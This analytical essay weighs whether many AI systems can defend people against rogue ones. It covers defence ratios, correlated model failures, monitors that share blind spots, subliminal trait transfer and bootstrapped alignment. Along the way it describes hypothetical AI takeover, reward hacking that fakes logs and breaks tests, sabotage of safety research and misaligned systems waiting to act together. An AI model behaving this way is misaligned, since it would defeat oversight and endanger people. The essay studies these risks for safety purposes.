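If AI makes attackers and defenders each ten times as effective, k doesn't change, but if it makes attackers thirty times as effective and defenders only ten times, k triples.

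Replying to a critic, Barak explained that the other AIs would have to dominate the misaligned ones completely, as the United States dominates North Korea. A balance like the one between the United States and Russia would not be enough. The United States has thousands of nuclear warheads and North Korea has around fifty, so by that measure his comparison implies a ratio not far from a hundred to one, which is much more than a majority.

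One weakness of the example is that nobody has disarmed North Korea. Other states tolerate its arsenal because attacking it would be very costly, and its government holds back partly because it wants to survive. The arrangement has also lasted because the country has stayed poor, which a rogue AI might not. If a rogue AI started with 1% of the world's AI capacity and grew that capacity by a fifth each year relative to everyone else's, it would hold about 10% after 13 years.

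Barak also rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology, civilisation will be devastated by default. Besides expecting aligned AIs to discover dangerous technologies first, Barak points out that Bostrom's 2019 paper assumed governments could do little to prevent such disasters, and that governments then imposed harsh restrictions very quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

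### An aligned tenth

In their thought experiment, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that each superintelligence has only a 10% chance of being aligned. They prefer a large population of superintelligences to a single ruler with a 10% chance of being safe, because by the law of large numbers about a tenth of the population will almost certainly be aligned.

Somebody who wants as much of the universe as possible to go well could be indifferent between a 10% chance of controlling the whole future and a guaranteed 10% share of it, because both give the same expected share. Most people care more about surviving and living decently than about owning other galaxies, so they should strongly prefer the guaranteed share, if it really is guaranteed.

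If aligned systems held a tenth of all AI capacity, they would have to be able to keep it. They could do so if an attacker would lose more than it gained, or if the unaligned systems had no interest in attacking. They might also be useful to one of the other groups, which is roughly what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have in mind when they compare humanity to a small state in a coalition. Suppose the unaligned systems form two factions with 46% and 44% of capacity. Neither has a majority without the aligned systems, which can therefore ask for protection in return for their support. If the factions hold 60% and 30%, the larger one already has a majority and doesn't need that support. Even in the first case, the two factions could make a deal with each other instead, as Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to do.

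Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that if conflict among the AIs is likely enough to last a long time, people might be safer taking a single gamble on one ruler. For example, suppose that people have a 10% chance of surviving that gamble, while a world with many superintelligences has a 2% chance each year of a war that kills everyone. The chance that people are still alive in the world with many superintelligences falls to 10% after about 114 years, and from then on the gamble would have been the safer choice. If the yearly chance of such a war is 0.2%, this takes about 1,150 years.

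The value of the aligned tenth therefore depends mostly on what the other nine tenths are like. An "unaligned" system could be one that would kill people to get what it wants, or one with odd preferences that would carry on doing a company's accounts during a war.

### A simple threshold

A deliberately crude rule helps to separate them. It is only an illustration, and neither Barak nor Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose it. Let a be the aligned share of AI capacity, m the hostile share and n the neutral share, as before. The defence holds when

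a ≥ k × m.

If there are no neutral systems, a is 1 − m, and the defence holds when a is at least k/(k + 1).

| Defence cost ratio, k | Aligned share needed | Largest hostile share the defence can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

The circularity charge is nearly right at the bottom of the table, where 99% of AI capacity must reliably defend people, because developers who achieved that would have more or less solved alignment. At the top, a bare majority is enough, and a civilisation could reach that while failing at alignment almost half the time.

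If all the other systems are hostile, the aligned tenth is enough under this rule only if k is at most 1/9, because each aligned unit would have to hold off nine hostile ones. If k is 10, a tenth is enough only when no more than 1% of all capacity is hostile, or about one unaligned unit in ninety.

By the law of large numbers, having more systems can also make the defence less likely to hold. Suppose that k is 10, that all systems are the same size, and that each is independently either aligned or hostile. The table gives the probability that the defence holds or, for a single system, that it is aligned.

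| Number of systems | Each is aligned with probability 90% | Each is aligned with probability 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 100 | 45% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 16% | nearly 100% |

With a thousand systems, the aligned share will almost certainly be close to its average. That is very good news if the average is 95%, which is above the 91% threshold, and bad news if it is 90%. Ten systems do worse than one in both columns because a single hostile system then holds 10% of all capacity, which is already too much. So more systems make people safer only when developers' success rate is above the threshold and there are enough systems for the average to be reliable. Below the threshold, people would do better to bet everything on one system, at least until the balance of power has some other advantage to offer. (The assumption of independence is doing a lot of work here, because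 similar training may make many systems fail together.)

### What neutral systems do to the numbers

Neutral systems can make the requirement much easier to meet. If 1% of capacity is hostile and k is 10, defenders need 10% to keep people safe, and the other 89% can continue doing commercial work without helping the defence. This is the strongest reply to the claim that a balance of power needs nearly all AI to be aligned.

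This only works if the neutral 89% stays neutral. If the rogue recruits 5% of it, or 4.45% of all capacity, the hostile share rises from 1% to 5.45%, and the aligned share needed rises from 10% to 54.5%. The original 10% is then less than a fifth of what is needed.

Extra defenders add only a small margin against defection. Suppose k is 10, 1% of AI capacity is hostile, and each unit is 1% of capacity. If defenders hold 20% of capacity, the defence fails once more than one of the 79 neutral units joins the rogue. If they hold 50%, it can survive four of the 49 neutral units joining, or about 8%. A defender that changes sides does slightly more harm than a neutral unit that joins the rogue, because it also weakens the defence. With 50% aligned, the defence survives the defection of only about 7% of its own members.

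Defenders can recruit neutral units as well. If the defence was just sufficient and the rogue recruits a fraction r of the neutral units, the defenders have to recruit at least k × r of them. In the example, where k = 10, they would need half of the original neutral units to match the rogue's 5%. If the rogue recruited more than one in eleven, even all the others would not be enough. Owners of loyal accounting programs could presumably order them to help, which the rogue can't do, so defenders may well recruit ten times as fast if they have some warning. Each neutral system that refuses the rogue's offer, whether from fear of losing or dislike of the act, reduces the number of units the defenders need by ten.

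Neutral systems may also slow a hostile AI by competing with it for paid work. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that defensive AIs could occupy economic niches so that a hostile AI can't earn money in them. Ordinary commercial systems would have the same effect, even if nobody deployed them for defense. A rogue AI that has to earn money to rent computers will grow more slowly if neutral systems already do the available work cheaply.

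The threshold itself is too sharp. Nobody should expect a defence with 10% of capacity to succeed every time and one with 9.9% to fail every time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point to economic models of conflict, in which each side's probability of winning depends on the ratio or the difference between the resources the two sides spend. In a simple ratio version, the defence holds with probability

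a / (a + k × m).

If 1% of capacity is hostile and k is 10, an aligned share of 10% gives the defenders only an even chance. A share of 50% gives them 83%, and even if all 99% that isn't hostile defends, the chance is only 91%. If fights are more decisive, and the formula uses the squares of a and k × m, the last two figures become 96% and 99%. The threshold marks the point where the two sides are evenly matched, so people would want to be well above it.

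### Several dangerous technologies at once

The rule can also be used to quantify the objection that defenders have to hold every domain, which *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls the "single domain theorem". The post gives speculative, qualitative estimates. It rates biology as strongly favouring the attacker and computer security as moderately so, and lists most other domains as uncertain.

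Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of capacity is hostile and that k is 2 in physical conflict, 5 in computer security and 30 in biology. If defenders can see which kind of attack is coming and all switch to it in time, they need enough capacity for the worst case, which is 30%. If each domain needs its own preparations, made in advance by defenders who can't be moved, they need 2% + 5% + 30% = 37%, because the attacker can use its 1% in whichever domain it chooses.

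With three domains the difference is small. But with ten technologies that each have a k of 10, flexible defenders would need 10% of capacity and inflexible ones would need 100%, which is impossible when 1% is hostile. So Barak's critic is right to worry about a burst of new weapons if defence means slow, specialised work such as stockpiling a treatment for each possible disease. Barak's view looks better where one measure works against many threats, as clean indoor air does against many airborne diseases, because defenders don't need separate capacity for each threat.

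### Lanchester's square law

Military theory gives one reason to expect numbers to count for more than the simple rule implies. In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for a battle in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. If A defenders fight M attackers, and each attacker destroys defenders q times as fast as each defender destroys attackers, then

dA/dt = −qM and dM/dt = −A,

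with time measured in suitable units. The quantity A² − qM² stays constant throughout the battle, so the defenders win if A is greater than √q × M.

Defenders can therefore beat attackers that each fight a hundred times as well by outnumbering them ten to one. This makes k 10 rather than 100, and with no neutral systems the aligned share needed falls from 99% to 91%. Lanchester also had a linear law for hand-to-hand fighting, where many fighters can't attack one opponent at once. Under that law, the defenders would need to outnumber the attackers a hundred to one.

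The square law also implies that defenders in a multipolar world, who belong to many different owners, lose most of the advantage of their numbers unless somebody brings them together. Sixty defenders fighting together beat thirty equally good attackers and lose only about eight units. If the same sixty arrive in six groups of ten, the thirty attackers destroy one group after another, and about 17 attackers survive.

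The law fits a battle between drones fairly well, but it fits most of a conflict between AI systems rather badly. A rogue AI would try to hide, and defenders can't all fire at an enemy they can't find. Systems that the rogue breaks into join the attack instead of dropping out, so the attacking force may grow during the fight. One software flaw can also disable thousands of identical defenders at once, and a released pathogen keeps spreading after defenders shut down the system that made it. Losses in these cases don't build up gradually in proportion to the number of opponents.

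### The Byzantine generals

Defenders must agree on whom to fight before they can fight together, even as the rogue's allies send them false messages. The computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analysed this kind of problem in 1982. In their story, several generals, some of them traitors, surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all choose the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's plan.

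With three generals and one traitor, this is impossible. Suppose the commander orders one lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant says he was told to retreat. Either the commander is a traitor who gave them different orders, or the second lieutenant is a traitor who is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. Lamport and his colleagues proved that, when generals can lie about what others told them, the loyal ones can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of the generals are traitors. In a world of 1,000 units, up to 333 could be traitors.

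If k is 1, the defenders need only half of all capacity under the simple rule, but they would need more than two thirds to be sure of agreeing on a plan. If k is 2 or more, they already need at least two thirds for the fighting, so the need to agree doesn't raise the requirement.

The result fits the problem imperfectly. It concerns only agreement, and generals who agree can still lose the battle. In the proof, a traitor is anyone who doesn't follow the procedure, so a neutral system would count as a traitor if it ignored its messages and as loyal if it passed them on honestly. If each general can sign messages in a way nobody can forge, the one-third limit disappears, and loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. AI agents can set up signatures for themselves, as the attackers of Hugging Face did within hours, though signatures help only if the recipients check them.

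The proof assumes that everyone knows how many generals there are. On a computer network, one rogue system could pose as a thousand and outvote everyone else. Bitcoin deals with the same problem by giving influence in proportion to computing work rather than to the number of accounts. A defence made up of strangers' AI systems would probably need something similar.

### What nobody knows about k

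All of these results depend heavily on k, and the people arguing about it are guessing its value. Barak's confidence in 5,000 biology experts against 50 amounts to a k of about 100. The critic who pressed him on mirror bacteria thought k could be well over 100 for that threat. For attacks meant to kill 90% of people, the critic put it above 10 and plausibly much higher than 100 for some period of technological development. At a k of 100, the defence fails if more than about 1% of capacity is hostile. At 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. The two sides' guesses overlap a good deal, so part of their disagreement is about how small the hostile share will be.

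The k that defenders need depends on how much harm people are willing to accept. Suppose, in line with Barak's view that the last stages of an extermination are the hardest, that defenders need a k of 100 to stop an attack from killing 90% of people, but only 10 to stop it from killing 99%. If 1% of capacity is hostile and 30% is aligned, the ratio is 30, so humanity survives but most people die. Barak's critic said this would not be much comfort to most people, and Barak agreed.

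For some technologies, k may have no useful value. Another participant gave the example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If someone could trigger it, no amount of defensive capacity would help afterwards, so the only defense would be to prevent anyone from triggering it. That would require something like mass surveillance, which would itself need a lot of trusted AI.

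The ratio will also change over time, and nobody can say how smoothly. The software results from DARPA's competition suggest that defenders can improve quickly, but the results measure the share of flaws that systems found and patched, not the capacity needed to stop an attacker. A better estimate would come from exercises in which a hostile AI with a known budget attacks a realistic network, and the organisers raise the defenders' budget until the attack fails. Repeating the exercise with stronger models on both sides would show whether k was rising or falling. The estimates would still apply only to attacks the organisers had thought of.

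### Counting compute instead of systems

If people measure intelligence in compute, as Barak suggests, then a, n and m are shares of computing power, and very little can be learned from the number of aligned systems.

The proportion of AI systems that are aligned doesn't determine whether the defence holds, because some systems may have far more compute than others. Suppose ten companies each run one powerful AI, and nine of the ten AIs are aligned. One company owns 55% of the world's compute, and the other nine own 5% each. If the hostile AI belongs to a small company, m is 5%, and the defence holds even with k at 10, because the others have 95%. If it belongs to the large company, m is 55%, and the defenders lose at any k of 1 or more.

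Barak hopes that most compute will belong to groups that are at least somewhat responsive to the public, as most money and weapons do now. One participant in the discussion agreed that things would probably be fine if power were spread out and most superintelligences were aligned at any given time, but expected power to be much more concentrated. Barak answered that this was a good reason to avoid such a world, and mentioned antitrust law. His reply is a fair answer about what people should do, but it gives no reason to expect that they will do it.

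Owners also have to use some of their compute for defence. Barak wants them to devote a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of it to safety research, monitoring and dealing with problems at all times. He worries that if they plan to work on safety first and put AI to productive use afterwards, there will be no clear moment to switch. If the fixed fraction is 5% and k is 10, this defence can handle a hostile share of up to 0.5%.

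Loyal systems doing other jobs are a reserve, but only if their owners can reassign them in time. A rogue that starts with 0.1% of the world's compute and doubles its holdings every day by breaking into more machines would overwhelm the 5% standing defence after a little more than two days. If owners can add another 60% of compute to the defence before then, the rogue needs about six days, which gives people nearly four more days to find it and cut it off. If the owners take a week to agree, the extra compute arrives too late. A company might reasonably be slow to hand its machines over to a defence it doesn't control, especially when the first reports are confused and stopping work is expensive.

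## Failures that strike many AI systems at once

Extra compute adds little to a defence if the AI systems running on it fail for the same reason as the existing defenders. The number of defenders is a good measure of their strength only when their failures are roughly independent.

### Twenty-five defenders

Suppose 25 defenders guard something important, each stays loyal with probability 0.9, and people are safe as long as a majority does. If lapses are independent, the defence fails only when 13 or more defenders happen to lapse together. The probability is the sum, from i = 13 to 25, of

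C(25, i) × 0.1<sup>i</sup> × 0.9<sup>25−i</sup>,

where C(25, i) is the number of ways to choose i defenders out of 25. The total is about 0.00000016, or one case in six million.

If there is also a 2% chance that one shared cause turns all 25, the risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00000016, or about 2%, which is more than 100,000 times higher. Adding defenders would hardly help, because a thousand would still fail together 2% of the time. Three fully independent defenders would have a 2.8% risk, so the 25 protect people only slightly better than three independent ones would.

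Tests on individual defenders would barely reveal this, because each is now loyal in 88.2% of cases instead of 90%. A tester would have to check whether the defenders lapse in the *same* cases.

The risk also depends on how many different models the defenders run on. If copies of one model always lapse together, the possibilities look like this:

| The 25 defenders | Risk with no other shared cause | Risk with a 2% shared cause |
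|---|---|---|
| 25 different models | 0.00002% | 2.0% |
| Five models, five copies of each | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| One model, 25 copies | 10% | 11.8% |

In the last column, going from one model to five lowers the risk by nine percentage points, but going from five to 25 lowers it by less than one.

### What could turn them together

Several things could act as the shared cause:

- *Copies of one model.* The copies have the same parameters, so whatever makes one lapse will probably make the others lapse too.
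- *A few base models.* Hundreds of products may run on a handful of models that companies have adapted by fine-tuning, a short period of further training.
- *Similar data and training methods.* Rival companies train on much the same internet text, use human ratings in similar ways and build on the same basic architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests these as reasons why three companies' models make similar forecasting errors.
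- *A common supplier.* A rogue AI that corrupts one cloud company or one widely used piece of software may reach every defender that depends on it.
- *One persuasive message.* An input designed to fool one model often fools others too, to the extent that they share structure, according to research that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises.

Similar training methods could make many AI systems fail at once even if the companies never shared anything. Christiano expects that as AI systems do work that people find hard to follow, developers will increasingly train them on the measured results of their actions. A system might then learn to score well by corrupting the measurement. It could start by flattering the person who rates it, then write code that breaks the rater's tests, then fake the logs. In the extreme case, it could disempower people so that nobody could ever lower its score.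 Two rival developers could both produce systems with this fault because both train on results. Nobody would see the worst of it until a takeover was possible, and a takeover could become possible for all the systems at about the same time. Christiano thinks this is plausible, and that if the problem is real, experiments will probably show it clearly beforehand.

### Hubinger's case that AI systems will be alike

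The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems will probably be *homogeneous*, meaning much alike, even if many companies and governments own them. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so its developer can cheaply run copies for every kind of work. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to rent a copy than to train a competitor. A government that insists on having its own system will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use the first advanced systems to help build later ones, which may inherit the earlier systems' loyalties.

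If Hubinger is right, usually either nearly all AI systems will be aligned, and people won't need a balance of power, or nearly all will be misaligned, and a balance of power won't help. Critics of the balance-of-power argument pose the same dilemma, but here it follows from the economics of training. Partial alignment, the one case in the earlier illustration where having many AIs made people safer, would be unlikely. Hubinger also expects similar systems to cooperate easily, and misaligned ones to give little warning because each can wait until they can all act together.

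Critics of this view mostly accept that the learning algorithms will be alike, but doubt that the trained models will be. A model's loyalty may depend a good deal on its fine-tuning, and companies will fine-tune a trading system differently from a tutor. Hubinger answers that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning only directs it to a task and doesn't change whether it is trying to do what its users want. The critics can also point out that someone could deliberately fine-tune a loyal system to be disloyal.

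Disloyal systems might also have different goals. If a failure in training leaves a system with a more or less random goal, two disloyal systems from separate training runs have no particular reason to help each other. Hubinger thinks that training favours goals that are simple stand-ins for what the developers wanted, so similar training would tend to produce the same wrong goals. Even then, the systems might not cooperate, since people are built very much alike and often fail to.

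Separate ownership is another reason to expect AI systems to differ. Each company wants its AI to serve that company, and it can inspect its own system's parameters and records, which a rival's AI usually can't do. Owners could also use any channel that disloyal AIs used to find one another. For example, an employee could pose as a disloyal AI and ask about the plan. If it is hard for people to find out what an AI wants, it may also be hard for another AI.

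Rivalry alone doesn't guarantee variety. The opposing sides in the Second World War built broadly similar fighters and battleships, because each wanted what worked. Two governments that believe they have solved alignment might likewise put similar AIs in charge of their cyber defences, and both be wrong about that for the same reason.

### How alike current models are

Researchers have mostly measured similarity by checking whether models make the same mistakes. They have to allow for chance, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if they are independent. The usual correction is

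(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

which is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, they would score (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take each model's confidence into account. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

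They also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The markers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. An AI that monitors others may likewise overlook faults it shares with them.

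Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at what models do when both are wrong:

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement between two models by about seven percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about eight. More accurate models agreed more even after controlling for both. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Buying defenders from both companies might therefore have added almost no variety.

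Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75<sup>20</sup>) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got none. If 20 AI monitors each caught a quarter of all plots, and the plots they caught overlapped as much as these employers' choices did, about a fifth of plots would get past all 20.

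#### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Models can agree often without having much in common, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two independent models each get 95% of easy questions and 25% of hard ones right, and half the questions are hard. Each is right 60% of the time overall, and from that the usual formula gives a 52% chance that they are both right or both wrong on a given question. The actual figure is about 77%, so the models will look closely related.

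In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, this time allowing for question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) But the correction can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share a good deal of their design and training, they found almost no correlation. With only similar models to learn from, the method treats any question they all get wrong as a hard one. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. If all AI defenders were alike, someone who could study only those defenders might therefore mistake them for a varied group.

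An attack that beats every defender is just as bad for the people relying on them whether it succeeds because it is hard to stop or because the defenders share a blind spot. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, since more varied systems would help only with a shared blind spot.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, handled question difficulty differently. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws models towards the same wrong answer. They also collected about 190,000 responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' responses compressed together, since texts that share patterns compress better together. They then removed the part of this measure that came only from which characters the models used.

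The pairs of models that wrote most differently made the same mistakes less often on ten unrelated tests. Their average score for shared error was 0.086, which is 48% lower than the 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike. Differences in what the responses meant predicted almost none of the variation in shared error, with scores of 0.139 and 0.141 at the two extremes. Even the most different pairs made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou compared only pairs, and they leave open whether a team of dissimilar models would perform better.

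Forecasting errors look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. A forecaster's error is its stated probability minus the outcome, so an event that surprises every forecaster pushes all their errors in the same direction.

### Similar mistakes and similar loyalties

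A rogue AI needs defenders to be disloyal or to be fooled. These studies measure mistakes, so they bear quite directly on whether defenders can be fooled. A monitor that doesn't recognise an attack has made a mistake, and if monitors from five companies tend to make the same mistakes, a rogue AI that gets past one has a good chance of getting past the rest.

Shared mistakes are weak evidence of shared disloyalty. Two models might give the same wrong date because they were trained on the same inaccurate web page, which has nothing to do with whether either would join a takeover. Models could also make very different mistakes and still share a goal that appears only when a takeover is possible. The studies do weaken the common assumption that different developers are bound to produce independent systems. Overlapping data and methods that give rival models the same errors could also give them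 the same motives, but nobody has shown that they do.

Records of misbehaviour would be better evidence, but few exist. Almost all the lapses in AISI's cybersecurity evaluation came from one of the seven models, which suggests real differences in conduct. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved much alike, but nearly all were copies of one model, so their behaviour is little evidence of how different models compare. Researchers could also check whether different models misbehave in the same scenes of a test like AISI's simulated workplaces. If two models each misbehave in 5% of scenes, and do so independently, both should misbehave in about 0.25% of scenes. A figure near 5% would mean that the same situations lead both to misbehave. This check would only cover situations that testers can simulate.

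### Traits that pass between models

Models might also come to share motives when one is trained on another's output. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal. A person checking the data would have found nothing wrong, because it contained no reference to cats. The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. If disloyalty spread this way, it could pass unnoticed between defenders that share a base model.

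Later work makes this look like a less reliable route. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The trait passed on best with a medium-sized add-on, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model.

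It also depended on the standing instruction the student saw. One student learned a preference for wolves while its instruction said it was ChatGPT. With that instruction in place, 98% of its answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. With the instruction blank, only 13% did, compared with about 9% before training.

This fragility makes accidental spread less of a worry, but it is a problem for testers, because a trait that appears under one instruction and almost vanishes under another resembles a concentrated lapse. Someone who tested the wolf student without the instruction would have found little. Nief and colleagues also mention the concern that a malicious person could use the effect to hide signals in training data, and such a person could choose the conditions that make it work.

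### Diversity as a remedy

The obvious remedy is to use defenders from separate developers, trained in different ways and run on several suppliers' machines. Software engineers have tried something similar for decades. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students each write a program alone to the same specification, and found that the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a recent repeat of the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, which also showed substantial shared failure.

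In another study it describes, twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. For example, if each program failed 10% of the time, five independent programs would produce a wrong majority 0.9% of the time. With less than half of that improvement, the rate would stay above 5%, which is still a worthwhile reduction.

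Diversity also has drawbacks. A company that gives up the best-known training method for variety may get a weaker model, which is a form of alignment tax. More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so choosing models that make different mistakes may also mean choosing less accurate ones. Each new design needs its own safety tests, so the same testing budget provides less assurance about each.

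Using more suppliers can also give a rogue AI more ways to break in. Suppose each of five suppliers has an independent 5% chance of a hidden flaw. If a rogue AI has to defeat a majority of them, its chance of success is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. If breaking any one of them is enough, its chance is 23%. Varied systems therefore make sense for monitors that check the same work, but they can be harmful where each system alone guards a separate entrance.

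The most serious drawback of adding developers is that each one might make a rogue AI. Suppose 25 defenders are divided equally among the developers, and each developer has a 1% chance of making a rogue in a given year. If one does, all of that developer's defenders are lost. Each remaining developer's defenders lapse together with probability 0.1, and the 2% shared cause still applies.

| Developers | Chance of a rogue in a year | Chance the defence then fails | Chance of both |
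|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 0.35% |
| 25 | 22% | 2.0% | 0.44% |

With these invented numbers, five developers are safer than one and slightly safer than 25. The single developer does worst because it makes both the rogue and the defenders. But if competition among the five raised each one's chance of making a rogue from 1% to 3%, the total risk would be about 1%, and the advantage would be gone. Hubinger's argument is somewhat reassuring because he expects the smaller and more reckless developers to arrive late, with systems well behind the leaders'. A developer could also train several different kinds of defender itself without adding companies to the race, though all its models would still depend on the same staff and computers.

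This variety doesn't protect against a persuasive message that works on every model. Owners could limit the damage by keeping defenders apart, so that no message reaches them all at once, and by letting only some of them read text from outside. But defenders kept apart are slower to warn one another and to combine against an attacker.

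## Whether partly aligned AI systems can align their successors

Varied AI defenders help only until the next generation of models arrives, and AI systems will do much of the work of building that generation. Hubinger worries that the new models may inherit disloyalty from the systems that build them. But loyalty might pass down in the same way, which gives proponents of the balance of power another reply to the circularity charge. They can say that nobody has to know today how to align a superintelligence, as long as today's systems are aligned enough to help people align slightly stronger ones, which can then help with the next, and so on.

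### A base case and a repeated step

The reply is structured like a proof by induction, in which a mathematician shows that a statement is true in the first case and that if it is true in one case, it is true in the next.

1. *Base case.* People have a model that is aligned well enough for them to use its help on a successor.
2. *Step.* Whenever people have such a model, they can use it to make a somewhat more capable one that is also aligned well enough.

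The base case requires fairly little of the helper. People can inspect much of what it produces, as they can with software patches, so it doesn't have to be a loyal defender in a war. But it does have to make a real effort. Anthropic's report on how Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage covers holding back effort on safety research and tainting the training data of future models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns*. Either could keep a model from aligning its successor without looking like an attack.

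Using a partly aligned AI to align its successor also requires that the AI can cope with a system more capable than itself, that people can tell whether the new model is aligned, and that the developer is willing to discard it if it isn't. The new model must then stay aligned through any later training. These conditions must hold for every successor, including the first one able to take over.

Some critics think the argument assumes its conclusion at the first step. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that the strategy has an "ordering error", because developers need alignment before they can use AIs safely and effectively. They complain that alignment "gets implicitly solved" somewhere in the story. This is a fair complaint about any plan in which untrustworthy AIs do research that nobody can judge, but it has less force if people can check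 the early work themselves.

### Ten steps

Unlike a step in a mathematical proof, each attempt to align a successor can fail, so the risks accumulate. If each of ten attempts succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. At 99% per attempt, the figure is about 90%.

Checking each new model improves the odds that every model in the sequence is aligned. Suppose a new model is misaligned 20% of the time, and checks catch 90% of the misaligned models without rejecting any aligned ones. The developer discards any model the checks catch and trains another. Out of 100 attempts, 80 aligned models and two misaligned ones pass, so about 2.4% of the models that pass are misaligned. Ten successive models would then all be aligned about 78% of the time.

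| Share of misaligned models the checks catch | Chance that a step fails | Chance that ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.25% | 98% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 78% |
| 50% | 11% | 31% |
| 0% | 20% | 11% |

Halving the size of each step doubles the number of steps, so it makes the whole sequence safer only if it cuts the risk per step by more than half. If the risk per step stayed at 2.4%, twice as many steps would succeed only 61% of the time.

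The 78% also depends on the second attempt being independent of the first. Suppose a training method either works or doesn't, so that in 20% of steps every model it produces is misaligned. In those steps, a developer that keeps retraining with the same method until a model passes the checks will eventually accept a misaligned one. The chance of failure per step goes back to 20%, and ten steps succeed 11% of the time, the same as with no checks. A developer can avoid most of this by treating a rejection as evidence against the method and changing it, but that takes time, and competitors may not wait.

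Flaws that persist from one step to the next have a more mixed effect. If one shared cause decided the outcome of all ten steps, the chain's chance of success would be closer to that of a single step than to that of ten independent steps, and so higher than the table shows. But a flaw that gets past the checks once will probably get past them again, and by then a misaligned model may be helping to run those checks.

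A balance of power can work even if some developers' chains break. Suppose five equally large developers each have a 78% chance of getting through ten steps, and that every broken chain ends in hostile AI. If one defending unit offsets one attacking unit, people need at least three of the five chains to hold, and the chance of that is 93%. If it takes four defending units to offset one attacking unit, they need at least four chains, and the chance is 70%. If it takes ten, they need all five, and the chance is 29%. The calculation treats the developers' failures as independent, which Hubinger would dispute.

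### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Carlsmith uses "AI for AI safety" to mean any strategy that relies heavily on future AI labour to deal with the alignment problem, without waiting for humans to make a radical breakthrough. He describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AIs help developers build more capable AIs. In the other, AIs that people can use safely help them develop safety methods, measure risks and restrain development when necessary, which lets people safely use stronger AIs. The second loop has to outpace the first or hold it back. He expects disaster if AI speeds up work on capabilities while alignment research stays at a human pace, at least if the alignment problem is fairly hard and nobody slows down much.

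The best time to do this work is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but still have no way to disempower humanity. In the later "spicy zone", AIs could take over and people depend on their choosing not to. People may be able to find and repair a failure that happens in the sweet spot. If the first six of ten steps fall there and people repair every failure, only a failure in the last four matters, and the chance of success rises from 78% to 91%. He says the sweet spot may not exist, because AIs may become dangerous as soon as they become useful, and that developers may rush through it if it does.

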